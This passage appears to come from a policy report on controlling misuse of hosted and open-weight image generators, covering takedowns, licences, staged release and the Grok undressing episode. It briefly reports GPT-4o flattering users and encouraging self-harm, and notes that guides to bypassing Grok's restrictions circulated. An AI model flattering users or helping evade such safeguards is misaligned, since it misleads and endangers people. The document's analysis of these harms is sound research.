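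The makers' influence is therefore mainly over people who don't care enough to switch, though these probably include many casual offenders.

### App stores

Apple reviews apps before listing them in its App Store and doesn't allow overtly pornographic ones. It can demand changes to Draw Things or remove it from the store. Nobody has this kind of influence over a front-end that people download directly from its author.

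Apple reviews the Draw Things app, but much of what the app can draw depends on models that users add later. Draw Things advertises that people can import community-made models and train LoRAs on their devices, so Apple has evidently allowed both. Apple would find it hard to assess every model a user might import, though it could require the app to include an output filter.

Age ratings are a more modest check. An older App Store listing for *Draw Things* rated the app 17+, and the current one warns of infrequent violence and mature or suggestive themes. Parents can use such ratings to block apps on a child's phone. This might stop some teenagers from making fake pictures of classmates, if their parents have set up the controls and the teenagers don't have another computer.

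App-store rules matter most on phones, where installing software from elsewhere is often difficult. Mac owners can install AUTOMATIC1111 without Apple's store. Still, a reviewer of Draw Things said that setting up Stable Diffusion on a Mac was "an absolute nightmare" before the app appeared, so removing the app would make local use harder, even though the weights would remain just as available.

### Image generators built into a phone

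Apple launched its own image generator, Image Playground, in December 2024. The weights are on the user's device, as with Draw Things, but Apple hasn't published them for other programs to use. Apple's software determines which requests to accept and what kinds of pictures to offer.

At launch, Image Playground offered drawn styles such as animation and illustration, but no photographic one. This is a simple and fairly effective safeguard against deepfakes, because few people will mistake a cartoon for a photograph. The restriction doesn't prevent insulting cartoons of real people, and it frustrates people with an innocent reason to want a realistic picture.

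Apple can change the styles or filters through a system update. In 2025, it added styles that use ChatGPT and send the request to OpenAI with the user's permission. The same app can generate one picture on the device and another on a server, where OpenAI's safeguards apply.

Apple's restrictions cover only its own model. An iPhone owner can install the Draw Things app and load a model that makes photorealistic images. Keeping a built-in generator closed can prevent it from adding to the problem of deepfakes but can't limit what other models on the phone produce.

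### What local use offers legitimate users

Most of the features that make local models hard to police also make them useful. A designer can work on an unreleased product without sending pictures of it to another company. Someone on a train or with poor internet access can keep working. According to Solaiman and colleagues, local hosting also guarantees that the user keeps the same version of a model, whereas a hosted one can change without notice. For an illustrator halfway through a book, keeping the same version may matter more than having the newest one.

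Generating pictures locally involves no fee, but the hardware and electricity cost money. If a suitable graphics card costs $300 and a hosted service charges three cents per picture, about what DALL-E 2 charged in 2022, the card pays for itself after 10,000 pictures. The electricity for all 10,000 costs less than a dollar, assuming the card uses 300 watts for five seconds per picture and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. A person who already owns a gaming computer saves money from the start, while a hosted service is cheaper for someone who would have to buy a card and wants only ten pictures a year.

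InvokeAI lets up to 10,000 jobs wait in its queue by default, so an artist can leave it running overnight to explore variations.

Local users also don't have to persuade an operator that a checker has made a mistake. A historian illustrating a massacre or an artist drawing nudes can turn off a checker that blocks their work, without risking a suspended account. They may even prefer a less accurate checker that only warns them, if they can look at the picture and decide for themselves.

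Prompts can still be exposed when the front-end runs locally. If someone makes a picture with AUTOMATIC1111's default settings and sends the original file to a client, the client may be able to read the prompt.

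## Withdrawing access after release

People who run a model on their own computers can keep the same version for as long as they like, so the developer can't take it back after discovering a serious problem. The operator of a hosted model can withdraw all or part of it much more easily.

The table lists the main options, roughly in order of how many people each one is aimed at:

| Step | Aimed at | What it leaves in place |
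|---|---|---|
| Banning an account | One user or business customer | The chance to open a new account |
| Patching a service | Everyone who uses the service | Any copies of the old weights outside it |
| Retiring a model | Everyone who uses that model on the service | Pictures people have already saved |
| Removing a download page | Everyone who hasn't downloaded the model yet | Existing copies and other download sites |
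| Ending a licence | Everyone the licence covers, including people with a copy | A working model on each user's computer |

Removing a download page and ending a licence are aimed at the most people, but neither stops an existing copy from running.

### Reversing a hosted release

Meta released a web demo of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, on 15 November 2022. Users soon got it to write confident nonsense in the style of a research paper or an encyclopaedia, and Meta took the demo down on 17 November. This ended access for most of the public, but Meta had also published the weights and left them available for researchers, so anyone with suitable hardware could still run the model and produce the same nonsense.

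OpenAI had more control over GPT-4o because it had never released the weights. On 25 April 2025 it began rolling out an update that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Casper and colleagues write that outside evaluation also found it encouraging self-harm. OpenAI first adjusted the model's system prompt, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The rollback took about a day, and users didn't have to do anything.

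Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight language model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss had had the same fault, OpenAI couldn't have switched its users back.

### What retirement costs users

OpenAI shut down DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 in its API on 12 May 2026. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of models it is retiring, the company gave notice almost six months earlier, on 14 November 2025. The reference page for DALL-E 2, *DALL·E 2*, now marks the model as shut down.

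OpenAI regularly retires older models as it launches ones it considers safer and more capable, and it doesn't link the shutdown to any particular danger. Retirement can still make a service safer, because users can't go back to an old model with weaker safeguards, as Stable Diffusion users did when version 2.0 disappointed them.

When a model is retired, customers have to change their software and test it again. Gino reported in *DALL-E closed May 12th 2026*, a post on a forum for MIT's app-building tool, that an app from 2025 had begun to show DALL-E errors. Gino didn't consider this a big problem, but a business with paying users might.

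OpenAI suggested three replacements for DALL-E 2 but scheduled all of them to close: gpt-image-1 on 23 October 2026 (less than six months after DALL-E 2), gpt-image-1-mini on 1 December 2026, and gpt-image-2 on 10 February 2027. A customer could therefore follow OpenAI's advice and have to switch again within nine months.

Notice periods have also become shorter. OpenAI now promises at least three months for image models, compared with six for most generally available models. It also gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o, which a customer on OpenAI's developer forum complained was "without required notice". Another customer wrote that "familiar voices matter" and asked OpenAI to keep two older speech models.

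When a provider withdraws a model, users can lose things they cannot replace. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with their base model, so customers can lose their own training work. It retired its video model Sora 2 in September 2026 without recommending an alternative. Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* advised people to download their old pictures before the DALL-E tool inside ChatGPT also closed. Researchers can no longer repeat experiments on DALL-E 2, but they can still run Stable Diffusion 1.4.

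### DeepNude

DeepNude was a desktop program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its anonymous maker withdrew it in June 2019, the day after Vice reported on it, and said that people were too likely to misuse it. The maker expected some copies to circulate, and they did. GitHub removed several the following month.

DeepNude ran on the user's own computer, so its maker could stop selling it but couldn't disable the copies people already had. Publicity may also have helped it spread. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of large spikes in activity on technical forums after media coverage of DeepNude and similar tools.

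### The disappearance of Stable Diffusion 1.5

It isn't always clear who has the right to withdraw a model. Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power, asked Hugging Face to remove it, saying it was leaked intellectual property. Hugging Face then reported in *Legal issue(s)*, a public discussion of the request, that Stability AI had changed its mind.

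Runway's page disappeared in late August 2024. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that people had downloaded the model more than 6 million times in the preceding month. The article's writers had been asking Hugging Face and Civitai why they offered a model whose training data included CSAM, and thought the removal was a response to their questions. Hugging Face said it hadn't taken the model down and referred them to Runway, which didn't reply, so the reason remains uncertain.

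Civitai kept the model and hundreds of versions derived from it. By 7 September, a community group also had a copy on Hugging Face itself. Hugging Face showed 3.77 million downloads for this copy in April 2025, and in November Hugging Face showed 2.36 million. The site's listings normally cover about the past month, so a rough comparison is possible:

| Date | Page | Monthly downloads |
|---|---|---|
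| August 2024 | Runway's original | Over 6 million |
| April 2025 | Community copy | 3.77 million |
| November 2025 | Community copy | 2.36 million |

The takedown may have made no lasting difference to downloads. They fell by at least 37% between the first two dates, but they fell by another 37% over the next seven months, when the page stayed up, and old models lose users anyway. The figures also leave out downloads from Civitai and elsewhere.

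### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a similar site, also restricted pornographic and celebrity models because of payment processors. Payment companies have influence that developers lack because a large distribution platform needs to take payments, while a downloaded model works without them.

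Civitai gave the original uploaders a short warning before it deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and volunteers used the time to copy models in bulk. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face.

The volunteers gave the copies generic names, so someone who searches Hugging Face for a celebrity won't find them. A separate website matches deleted models with their copies, partly by file hash. Hugging Face could presumably use the same hashes to find and remove the copies. It didn't answer when 404 Media asked whether it planned to moderate them, and its content policy didn't explicitly ban models of real people.

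Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) recommend in *Monet* that distribution platforms share the hashes of models they have banned. This would catch exact copies but not altered ones. It could still achieve a lot, since a small group did much of the copying. For one archive site, Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 copied files on Hugging Face to 424 accounts, few enough for a company of Hugging Face's size to review by hand.

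They also found signs of copying after an earlier rule change. Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, and the next day a large batch of its models appeared on the archive site. A one-day surge looks more like a few archivists copying models in bulk than thousands of model makers deciding to leave. New models for prohibited or restricted uses kept appearing on Civitai at almost the same rate, with 451 in April and 446 in May.

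### How much a takedown reduces use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes removing a model from hosting sites as a significant barrier for many casual misusers, although motivated people can still find copies. This seems right, but nobody has measured the effect well.

Wang and colleagues found that Civitai had already removed 997 (12%) of the 8,318 harmful models they counted on the archive site. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied sexual models shared on a 4chan board. Almost all the links led to a single archive, and 63% of the models there had been deleted from their original site at least once.

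The gap between 12% and 63% probably reflects the choice of models. Wang and colleagues included many that imitate copyrighted characters, while Cui and colleagues looked at links in a community that makes fake nudes. Both studies counted only models that people could still download, so neither figure is the share of deleted models that survive.

404 Media's figures are closer to a survival rate, since they are based on the deleted models. About one in ten of those turned up on Hugging Face. The true survival rate is probably higher, because the search relied on a single archive website and there may be copies elsewhere.

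Medeiros and colleagues studied another 4chan community and found a brief rise in mentions of models, adapters and similar resources in July and August 2025. They suggest that Civitai's ban may have pushed people there, but their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't compare activity before and after it. For one user, adapters had become harder to find, but only until they asked where to look and another user suggested a different site.

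*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) makes a more careful comparison, although it concerns finished pictures and videos instead of models. It examines the closure of MrDeepfakes, a major site for sexual deepfakes, which shut down in May 2025 after losing a service provider. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing such material without consent. The study used the ordinary pornography sections of three other sites to estimate how their deepfake sections would have developed without these events. Deepfake activity rose above the estimate on all three.

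Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the shutdown and the new law moved activity without suppressing it. They show convincingly that the other sites didn't shrink. But they didn't subtract the activity that ended when MrDeepfakes shut down, so the total could still have fallen. Better AI tools could also have increased deepfakes faster than ordinary pornography, and on one site the rise began before the shutdown.

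A takedown also does more good if it comes early. Suppose that 1,000 people a month download a new adapter. Removing its page stops 60% of later downloads, and everyone else finds a copy. With these invented numbers, the results after a year would be:

| Page removed after | People who have the adapter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 12,000 | None |
| 1 month | 5,400 | 55% |
| 6 months | 8,400 | 30% |
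| 10 months | 10,800 | 10% |

Distribution platforms that check adapters at upload could therefore prevent much more use than those that wait for complaints. Cui and colleagues likewise recommend focusing on stopping harmful models before publication. A warning period before deletion, like Civitai's, allows more use because it gives people time to make copies.

### What the licences require

The original Stable Diffusion came with the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence (RAIL stands for Responsible AI License). The licence lists forbidden uses, and these restrictions also bind anyone who receives a copy or a fine-tuned version from someone else.

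Under OpenRAIL-M, the developer also reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", and users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But the developer has no way to remotely restrict the use of an ordinary weights file. The copyright permission is also irrevocable, so the developer can't withdraw it from people who follow the licence.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* gives the developer far more formal power. It requires filters or a review of the output, and bans creating NCII or CSAM and bypassing the model's protections. The license ends automatically if the user breaks it, and Black Forest Labs can end it at any time by giving notice. The user must then stop using the model and any fine-tuned versions of it.

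These terms don't apply to the two smallest FLUX.2 models, the [klein] 4B versions, which Black Forest Labs released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses.

| | OpenRAIL-M | FLUX Non-Commercial | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FLUX.2 [dev] | FLUX.2 [klein] 4B |
| Harmful uses forbidden | Yes | Yes | No |
| Commercial use of the model | Allowed | Needs a separate licence | Allowed |
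| Filters or review required | No | Yes | No |
| Developer can end it at any time | No | Yes | No |

The most permissive licence therefore applies to the models that are easiest to run at home. Black Forest Labs may have thought this acceptable because the [klein] models did best in its safety tests. The difference in licences matters mainly to businesses, since few home users are likely to read the licence or worry about being sued for breaking it.

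### Who can enforce a licence

The developer can enforce a licence, but a person whose face appears in a fake nude usually can't. The FLUX licence, for example, gives no rights to third parties. A victim would have to rely on laws such as those on privacy or intimate images.

The developer also needs to know who broke the licence. A company that sells access to a model is easy to find and has money to lose. Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for an open-weight model, which fairly describes private use at home. There seems to be no public court judgment against a home user for breaking an image model's use restrictions.

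Developers mostly enforce their rights by asking websites to remove material. After LLaMA's weights leaked, Meta got GitHub to remove a program for downloading them by sending a copyright notice, but the weights continued to circulate. Such notices may also lack a legal basis, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights.

Black Forest Labs says it may ban users or developers who violate its policies, in addition to sending takedown requests. It publishes no figures for either, so it is hard to tell how often the company uses these measures or whether they work.

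A company may also disguise the model it uses. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests for whether two models were trained independently, which could help a developer show that a supposedly new model is a fine-tuned copy of its own. The developer could use such a test only if the suspected copy's weights were published.

### Laws against tools made for abuse

A criminal law can apply to people who never accepted a licence, but many laws on fake intimate images cover the images, not the software used to make them. Medeiros and colleagues point out that US law holds people accountable for posting such images, and platforms for hosting them, but not the people who supply the models or teach others to use them.

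The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, also targeted the tools. It proposed making it a crime to create, adapt, possess or supply an AI model designed to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. In December 2025 the government said it would also ban nudification tools.

An offence of this kind covers someone who has downloaded a model but hasn't yet made a picture, and someone who uploads the model again after a takedown. It also gives distribution platforms a strong reason to act. But police still have to find the file, and the offence applies only to models made or adapted for abuse. An adapter trained for that purpose would qualify, but a general-purpose model like Stable Diffusion normally would not, even if some people misuse it.

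### Releasing a model in stages

Developers can't recall published weights, so their best chance to change their plans comes before publication. A staged release, like OpenAI's release of GPT-2, is meant to provide that chance.

The first stage has to be large enough to reveal rare problems. Suppose one user in 1,000 would discover a serious problem. A preview with 100 users has about a 10% chance of including such a person, one with 1,000 users has a 63% chance, and one with about 3,000 has a 95% chance. The real chances are probably lower, because developers tend to invite well-behaved people, and someone who plans to misuse a model may wait for the weights.

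A developer also learns little from a hosted preview about what people will do once they can change the model, unless the preview includes fine-tuning on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues suggest normally leaving the training data unrestricted at this stage, so that malicious users have little reason to hide what they are doing. This should give a more realistic picture of misuse, but it may also mean the developer helps people build harmful models. The developer would at least need to keep those models on its servers and check what they produce.

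A gated download is a riskier first stage than a hosted preview. The weights of both LLaMA and Stable Diffusion leaked while only approved researchers were supposed to have them. A developer that finds a problem during a hosted preview can close the preview, but after a gated download it depends on everyone deleting the file.

Staged release also works only if the developer is willing to stop the rollout. A company that has already promised a release date to investors or customers may treat the preview as publicity and ignore what it learns.

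### Keeping part of the model back

Casper and colleagues discuss three experimental designs that would let users run part or all of a model on their own hardware without giving them full control. They see these as possible steps before an open release.

In split deployment, some of the model's layers run on the user's device and others on the developer's server. The device sends its intermediate numbers to the server, which returns the result. If the developer switches off the server, the copies on users' devices stop working. The developer can also require an account and limit how often people use the model.

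The delay is a serious problem for image generators because the device has to contact the server at every step of noise removal. If a picture takes 50 steps and each exchange adds 50 milliseconds, the user waits an extra 2.5 seconds. This would be tolerable for a single picture but annoying for someone making hundreds. The model also wouldn't work offline.

Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, or train replacements by studying what the server sends back. Casper and colleagues report that this is easy when the hidden part is small. Hiding more of the model might help, but the server would then do more of the computation, and the design would lose much of its advantage over ordinary hosting. It isn't yet clear how the resources an attack needs grow with the size of the model or the hidden share.

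Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, which check that they are allowed to run it. A developer could perhaps make that permission expire, which would come close to recalling the model. But users would need specialised hardware, and few people will replace a working graphics card with one they control less. Casper and colleagues think the method could be useful in niche applications at best.

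The third design uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer publishes an encrypted model and keeps the only means of preparing prompts for it. Users do the heavy computation themselves but need the developer's help with every prompt, which the developer can refuse. Current systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than Stable Diffusion, which has about a billion, or FLUX.2 [dev], which has 32 billion.

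## Misuse under each access mode

Hosted services can block requests, ban users and withdraw a model. Developers of open-weight models can do little of this after release. If these powers reduce harm, misuse should be less common with hosted models than with open-weight models of similar quality. Nobody has tested this well, partly because hosted and local misuse leave different traces.

### What people can count

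Outsiders usually learn about forbidden requests to hosted models only from what the operators publish, such as OpenAI's filter results. For models run locally, researchers can count the adapters, posts about models and pictures that people share, but not what people keep private.

Police sometimes find local misuse through the groups where people share the results. Kamachee and colleagues mention a 2025 operation against an international online community for AI-generated CSAM, for which Europol announced 25 arrests. Someone who never joins such a group is much harder to find.

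The best-known statistics don't separate the access modes. Reports to NCMEC that involved generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. These reports cover images and text, including guides to grooming children. Companies file most of them, so better detection also raises the count.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online, reported in January 2026 that it had found 26,362% more photorealistic AI videos of abuse in 2025 than in 2024, or about 265 times as many. Such a large multiple suggests that the 2024 count was very small, and the number of videos analysts found may have grown faster or slower than the number people made. Still, better detection alone seems unlikely to explain the increase.

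Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM, citing the foundation's earlier work among other sources. This is strong evidence about which tools offenders choose, but weaker evidence about how much abuse material would exist if developers had kept those models on their own servers, since some offenders would have looked for other tools.

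### Which video models people use for sexual content

Kamachee and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to find out which open-weight video models people use for sexual content. They started with general-purpose video models from 2024 or later that had more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, which in October 2025 came to ten model families. They explored more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, most of which offered no way to count anything. They settled on six large Reddit forums (three sexual, three ordinary), Civitai, and a site that archives Civitai's models.

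On Reddit, the researchers searched for each model's name and recorded the number of results. On Civitai and the archive, they searched with the sexual-content filter on and then off, and took the difference as the number of sexual models. They also counted videos on Civitai, using explicit search words to find the sexual ones.

The table gives each family's share of the sexual results, with its share of the ordinary results in brackets. The last row adds up the other six families.

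| Model family | Reddit results | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40% (16%) | 62% (41%) | 94% (91%) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% (24%) | 8% (9%) | Not available |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% (9%) | 16% (24%) | 5% (3%) |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% (11%) | 6% (3%) | 1% (6%) |
| Six others | 8% (41%) | 9% (24%) | Under 0.1% (under 0.1%) |

Wan's 94% share of sexual videos on Civitai is the least informative figure, because Wan also accounted for 91% of the ordinary videos there. The Reddit figures are better evidence that Wan is especially associated with sexual content, since its share was two and a half times as high in the sexual forums as in the ordinary ones, although Stable Video Diffusion was slightly ahead of it there.

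All ten families have public weights, yet some hardly appear in the sexual results. Cosmos had 6% of the ordinary Reddit results and less than 0.1% of the sexual ones. It was the only family whose technical report described testing for sexual content in any detail. That testing may have helped keep its share of sexual results low, but NVIDIA built Cosmos for robotics and similar work, so it probably never attracted the same users.

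These counts of search results have obvious weaknesses. A short name like "Wan" may match unrelated posts. The counts also include people who asked for help with a model but made nothing, and they miss prolific users who never post. Kamachee and colleagues had to use sexual content in general as a stand-in for NCII because searching for NCII raises legal and ethical problems, so much of what they counted may show invented people or adults who consented.

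Kamachee and colleagues separately compared the open models with Grok Imagine, xAI's hosted generator, which deliberately allowed sexual videos. Grok accounted for 12.7% of the sexual discussions in their Reddit sample. For every 100 results in the ordinary forums, it had 58 in the sexual ones, compared with 139 for Wan and 104 for Stable Video Diffusion. Grok's ratio was close to the average for the open models, since the paper's figures imply about 55 for all ten open-weight families together. The paper describes Grok's ratio as substantially lower than those of the open models, which is true of Wan and Stable Video Diffusion but not of the ten families combined.

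For still images, Kamachee and colleagues cite several studies, including *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025), which examines the rise of easily accessible deepfake generators. They use it as evidence that Stable Diffusion and Flux are the main models behind realistic sexual deepfakes, and that Civitai is by far the most prominent site for models specialised in sexual content.

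A May 2026 search of Civitai and Hugging Face for words that often appear in the names of models made for NCII or CSAM found more than 29,000 models. Most of those words also have innocent uses, so this is not a count of abusive models. The result still suggests that the platforms' moderators had plenty of work left a year after Civitai banned models of real people.

### Grok in the winter of 2025–26

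xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that can also generate images, on its own servers and has never needed to publish the weights of its image generator to offer it. People can use Grok on its own website and app, or on the social network X, which has the same owner. In August 2025 xAI added a mode for adult content to the website. On X, users could reply to somebody's photograph and ask the Grok account to alter it, and the result appeared in public under the original post.

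During December, more and more users asked Grok to undress people. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, analyses 20,000 images that the Grok account posted between 25 December and 1 January. In 53% of them, people wore very little, and 81% of those people were women. About 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be under 18. Simple requests worked, so users didn't have to trick the system.

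Outsiders could measure this misuse unusually well, since the pictures were public. Several groups did:

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Genevieve Oh | One hour on 8 January | Sexualised images | 7,751 |
| The New York Times | Nine days | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million, or 41% |
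| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group | Around the same time | Sexualised images of men, women or children | About 3 million, or 65% |

Oh's first count comes from Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), and the second from Kamachee and colleagues, who describe it as the peak. It probably wasn't the peak, because the New York Times (2026) estimated 1.8 million images in nine days, an average of about 8,300 an hour, and called that estimate conservative. The counts used different definitions and methods, so 7,751 is best understood as the highest hourly figure that Oh reported.

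CCDH used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 Grok images and scaled up the result to all 4.6 million that Grok had made, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It estimated the number of sexualised images of children the same way. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites this estimate as "at least 23,000" CSAM images. But the estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample. Random variation alone means the total could be anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition of CSAM. Even 18,000 would be appalling for a service that could have refused the requests.

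TechSpot reports that the other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour between them, so Grok's rate was about 85 times as high. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in how many images people made. Grok published its results automatically, while many other tools deliver images privately, and the Grok figure includes suggestive images as well as nudes.

Public posting also added to the harm. Researchers pointed out that Grok had a distribution system built in, Fortune (2026) reports. A woman might find the altered picture under her own post, where her friends and colleagues could see it. Fortune also reports that many victims said X hadn't answered their reports.

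### What xAI changed

On 3 January, Musk wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. This was a threat to users and didn't change the service. Two changes followed:

- **9 January:** Grok on X began to require a paid subscription for generating and editing images. The standalone app still let people generate pictures for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).
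- **14 January:** X announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, for paying users as well. The Decoder adds that X also blocked the generation of such images in countries where they are illegal.

AI Forensics found that the share of the Grok account's images showing people in very little clothing fell from around half at the turn of the year to under 10% by 13–14 January. This is good evidence that a hosted service can cut misuse quickly. It doesn't establish which change was responsible, since the share had already fallen by the time X announced the second one. xAI may have tightened its filters earlier without saying so, or paying users may have asked for different things.

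The number of images showing people in very little clothing probably fell even more than their share of all images. Verified users, who usually pay for their accounts, made 22% of all images before 9 January and nearly all of them afterwards. Before that date, 53 of every 100 images showed people in very little clothing. If verified users kept making as many images as before, there would then be only 22 images for every 100 made earlier, and at most two would be of this kind, a fall of about 96%. The real figure is unknown because some people may have subscribed to keep using the feature.

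The response on X was slow for a hosted service. OpenAI began rolling back its flattering version of GPT-4o about three days after releasing it. The first restriction on X came about two weeks after AI Forensics' sample began, and AI Forensics says the requests had been escalating throughout December. At the rate Oh measured, each day of delay added about 160,000 images.

The changes were also incomplete. AI Forensics found that people could still make sexualised images with Grok on 20 January. The pictures on the website, which had no public feed, were far more explicit than those on X. The overwhelming majority of the 2,000 Grok conversations AI Forensics examined contained nudity or sexual activity. Its brief doesn't explain how it selected them, so the sample isn't a reliable measure of how people normally used the website.

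Five months later, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The article also reports that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly, and that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, had put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a stock-market filing.

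xAI had every technical advantage of a hosted service. But according to documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of monthly users. Hosting a model gives its operator control over misuse, but the operator still has to want to use that control and pay for the staff and software.

OpenAI ran DALL-E 2 under the same hosted access mode, and there is no known case of anyone using that model at scale to make NCII of particular people. A regulator that assumes hosted models are safe would therefore miss most of the differences between the two services.

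### What regulators have decided

Almost a year later, neither of the two main European investigations has reached a decision. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened its case on 12 January 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists it as still open in October, with no findings on whether X broke the law. If Ofcom finds a violation, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

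Ofcom found that accounts without an age check could sometimes see pornography on X, and X fixed this when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the parts of its investigation about protecting children from legal pornography so that it could concentrate on illegal content such as NCII and CSAM.

The standalone version of Grok was harder for Ofcom to regulate. In February, Ofcom decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert. The UK's Online Safety Act covers AI images shared on a social network in the same way as any other post, but Katten, a law firm, explains that the Act excludes some chatbots that interact only with their own user.

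EU law has a similar gap. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess and reduce serious risks on its platform, but AI Forensics points out that the Act didn't cover Grok's own website and apps. The rules for the same company's image generator could therefore be quite different depending on where someone used it.

Vergnolle wrote on 3 December that the European Commission's investigation would test that Act. None of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of CSAM as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X or related closely enough that X should have included it.

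Malaysia and Indonesia acted much faster and blocked Grok on 12 January. Governments can block a hosted service because it has an address and an owner, but they have no similar way to block a file already on people's computers.

Some laws target the developer under any access mode. In April 2025, for example, Arkansas passed a law that lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used for deepfakes if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. In principle, the law could also apply to developers who release open weights. A court would then have to decide whether a filter that any user can delete is a reasonable safeguard.

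### Commercial "nudify" services

"Nudify" services turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Kamachee and colleagues describe how open-weight models end up in these services. A developer publishes a model, other people train versions of it for sexual content and share them on distribution platforms, and a business builds a simple website or app that runs one. Customers need no technical skill because they only have to upload a photograph and wait a few minutes.

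An app that sells fake nudes is a hosted service from the customer's side. But fake nudes are the operator's product, so it uses accounts and limits to collect payment, not to prevent misuse. The model's original developer can't cut the operator off either, because the operator has its own copy of the weights.

Graphika, a company that studies online networks, found that 34 providers of synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Spam advertising for these services had increased by more than 2,000% since the start of 2023. Some visitors were probably only curious, and one person may have visited several sites, so there were far fewer customers. The figures also don't separate services that ran open-weight models from those that used older software.

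Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that make CSAM. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban also affects companies that don't set out to sell fake nudes. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers need adequate technical safeguards against such material, for example abuse detection and safe prompt design, before they can put their systems on the EU market. These are easy enough to add to a hosted service, but it is less clear how the requirement applies to a downloadable model whose filter the user can remove.

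A day after the EU's ban on AI nudification took effect, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudify websites, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is far too short to judge the law, but the operators may be hard to fine, and some may not care about operating lawfully in the EU.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Targeted and Ignored* that most of the harm occurs on small websites, often based outside the EU. They searched 200 sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and connected 50 of them with sexual deepfakes, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women. That count includes old search results whose pages may no longer exist. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Pages about 22 members put links to nudify tools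 beside their portraits or biographies.

Shultz and colleagues recommend duties for the companies these sites depend on, such as payment providers, app stores, web hosts and domain registrars. This seems more promising than pursuing each site, because payment processors have already made Civitai change its rules. They also want the EU's ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models. Neither step would do much to stop someone who runs a model at home without paying for a service.

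### Marginal risk

People who disagree about open weights often disagree about what to compare them with. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued for looking at marginal risk, which is the risk an open model adds beyond that already posed by closed models and older technology. Estimating it requires identifying a particular threat, assessing how serious it already was and how well existing defences worked, looking for evidence that open models made it worse, and asking how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.

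A harmful output alone proves little about how much risk a model adds. If a chatbot repeats instructions that anyone can find in a library, the marginal risk may be close to zero. By contrast, the first capable open-weight image models added a great deal to the threat of fake nudes. People made these with photo-editing software long before 2022, but Kamachee and colleagues describe this as slow work that required experience, and say the AI tools of the time gave inconsistent results. Stable Diffusion and the methods for teaching it new faces made it quick and cheap to produce convincing fakes from a few photographs.

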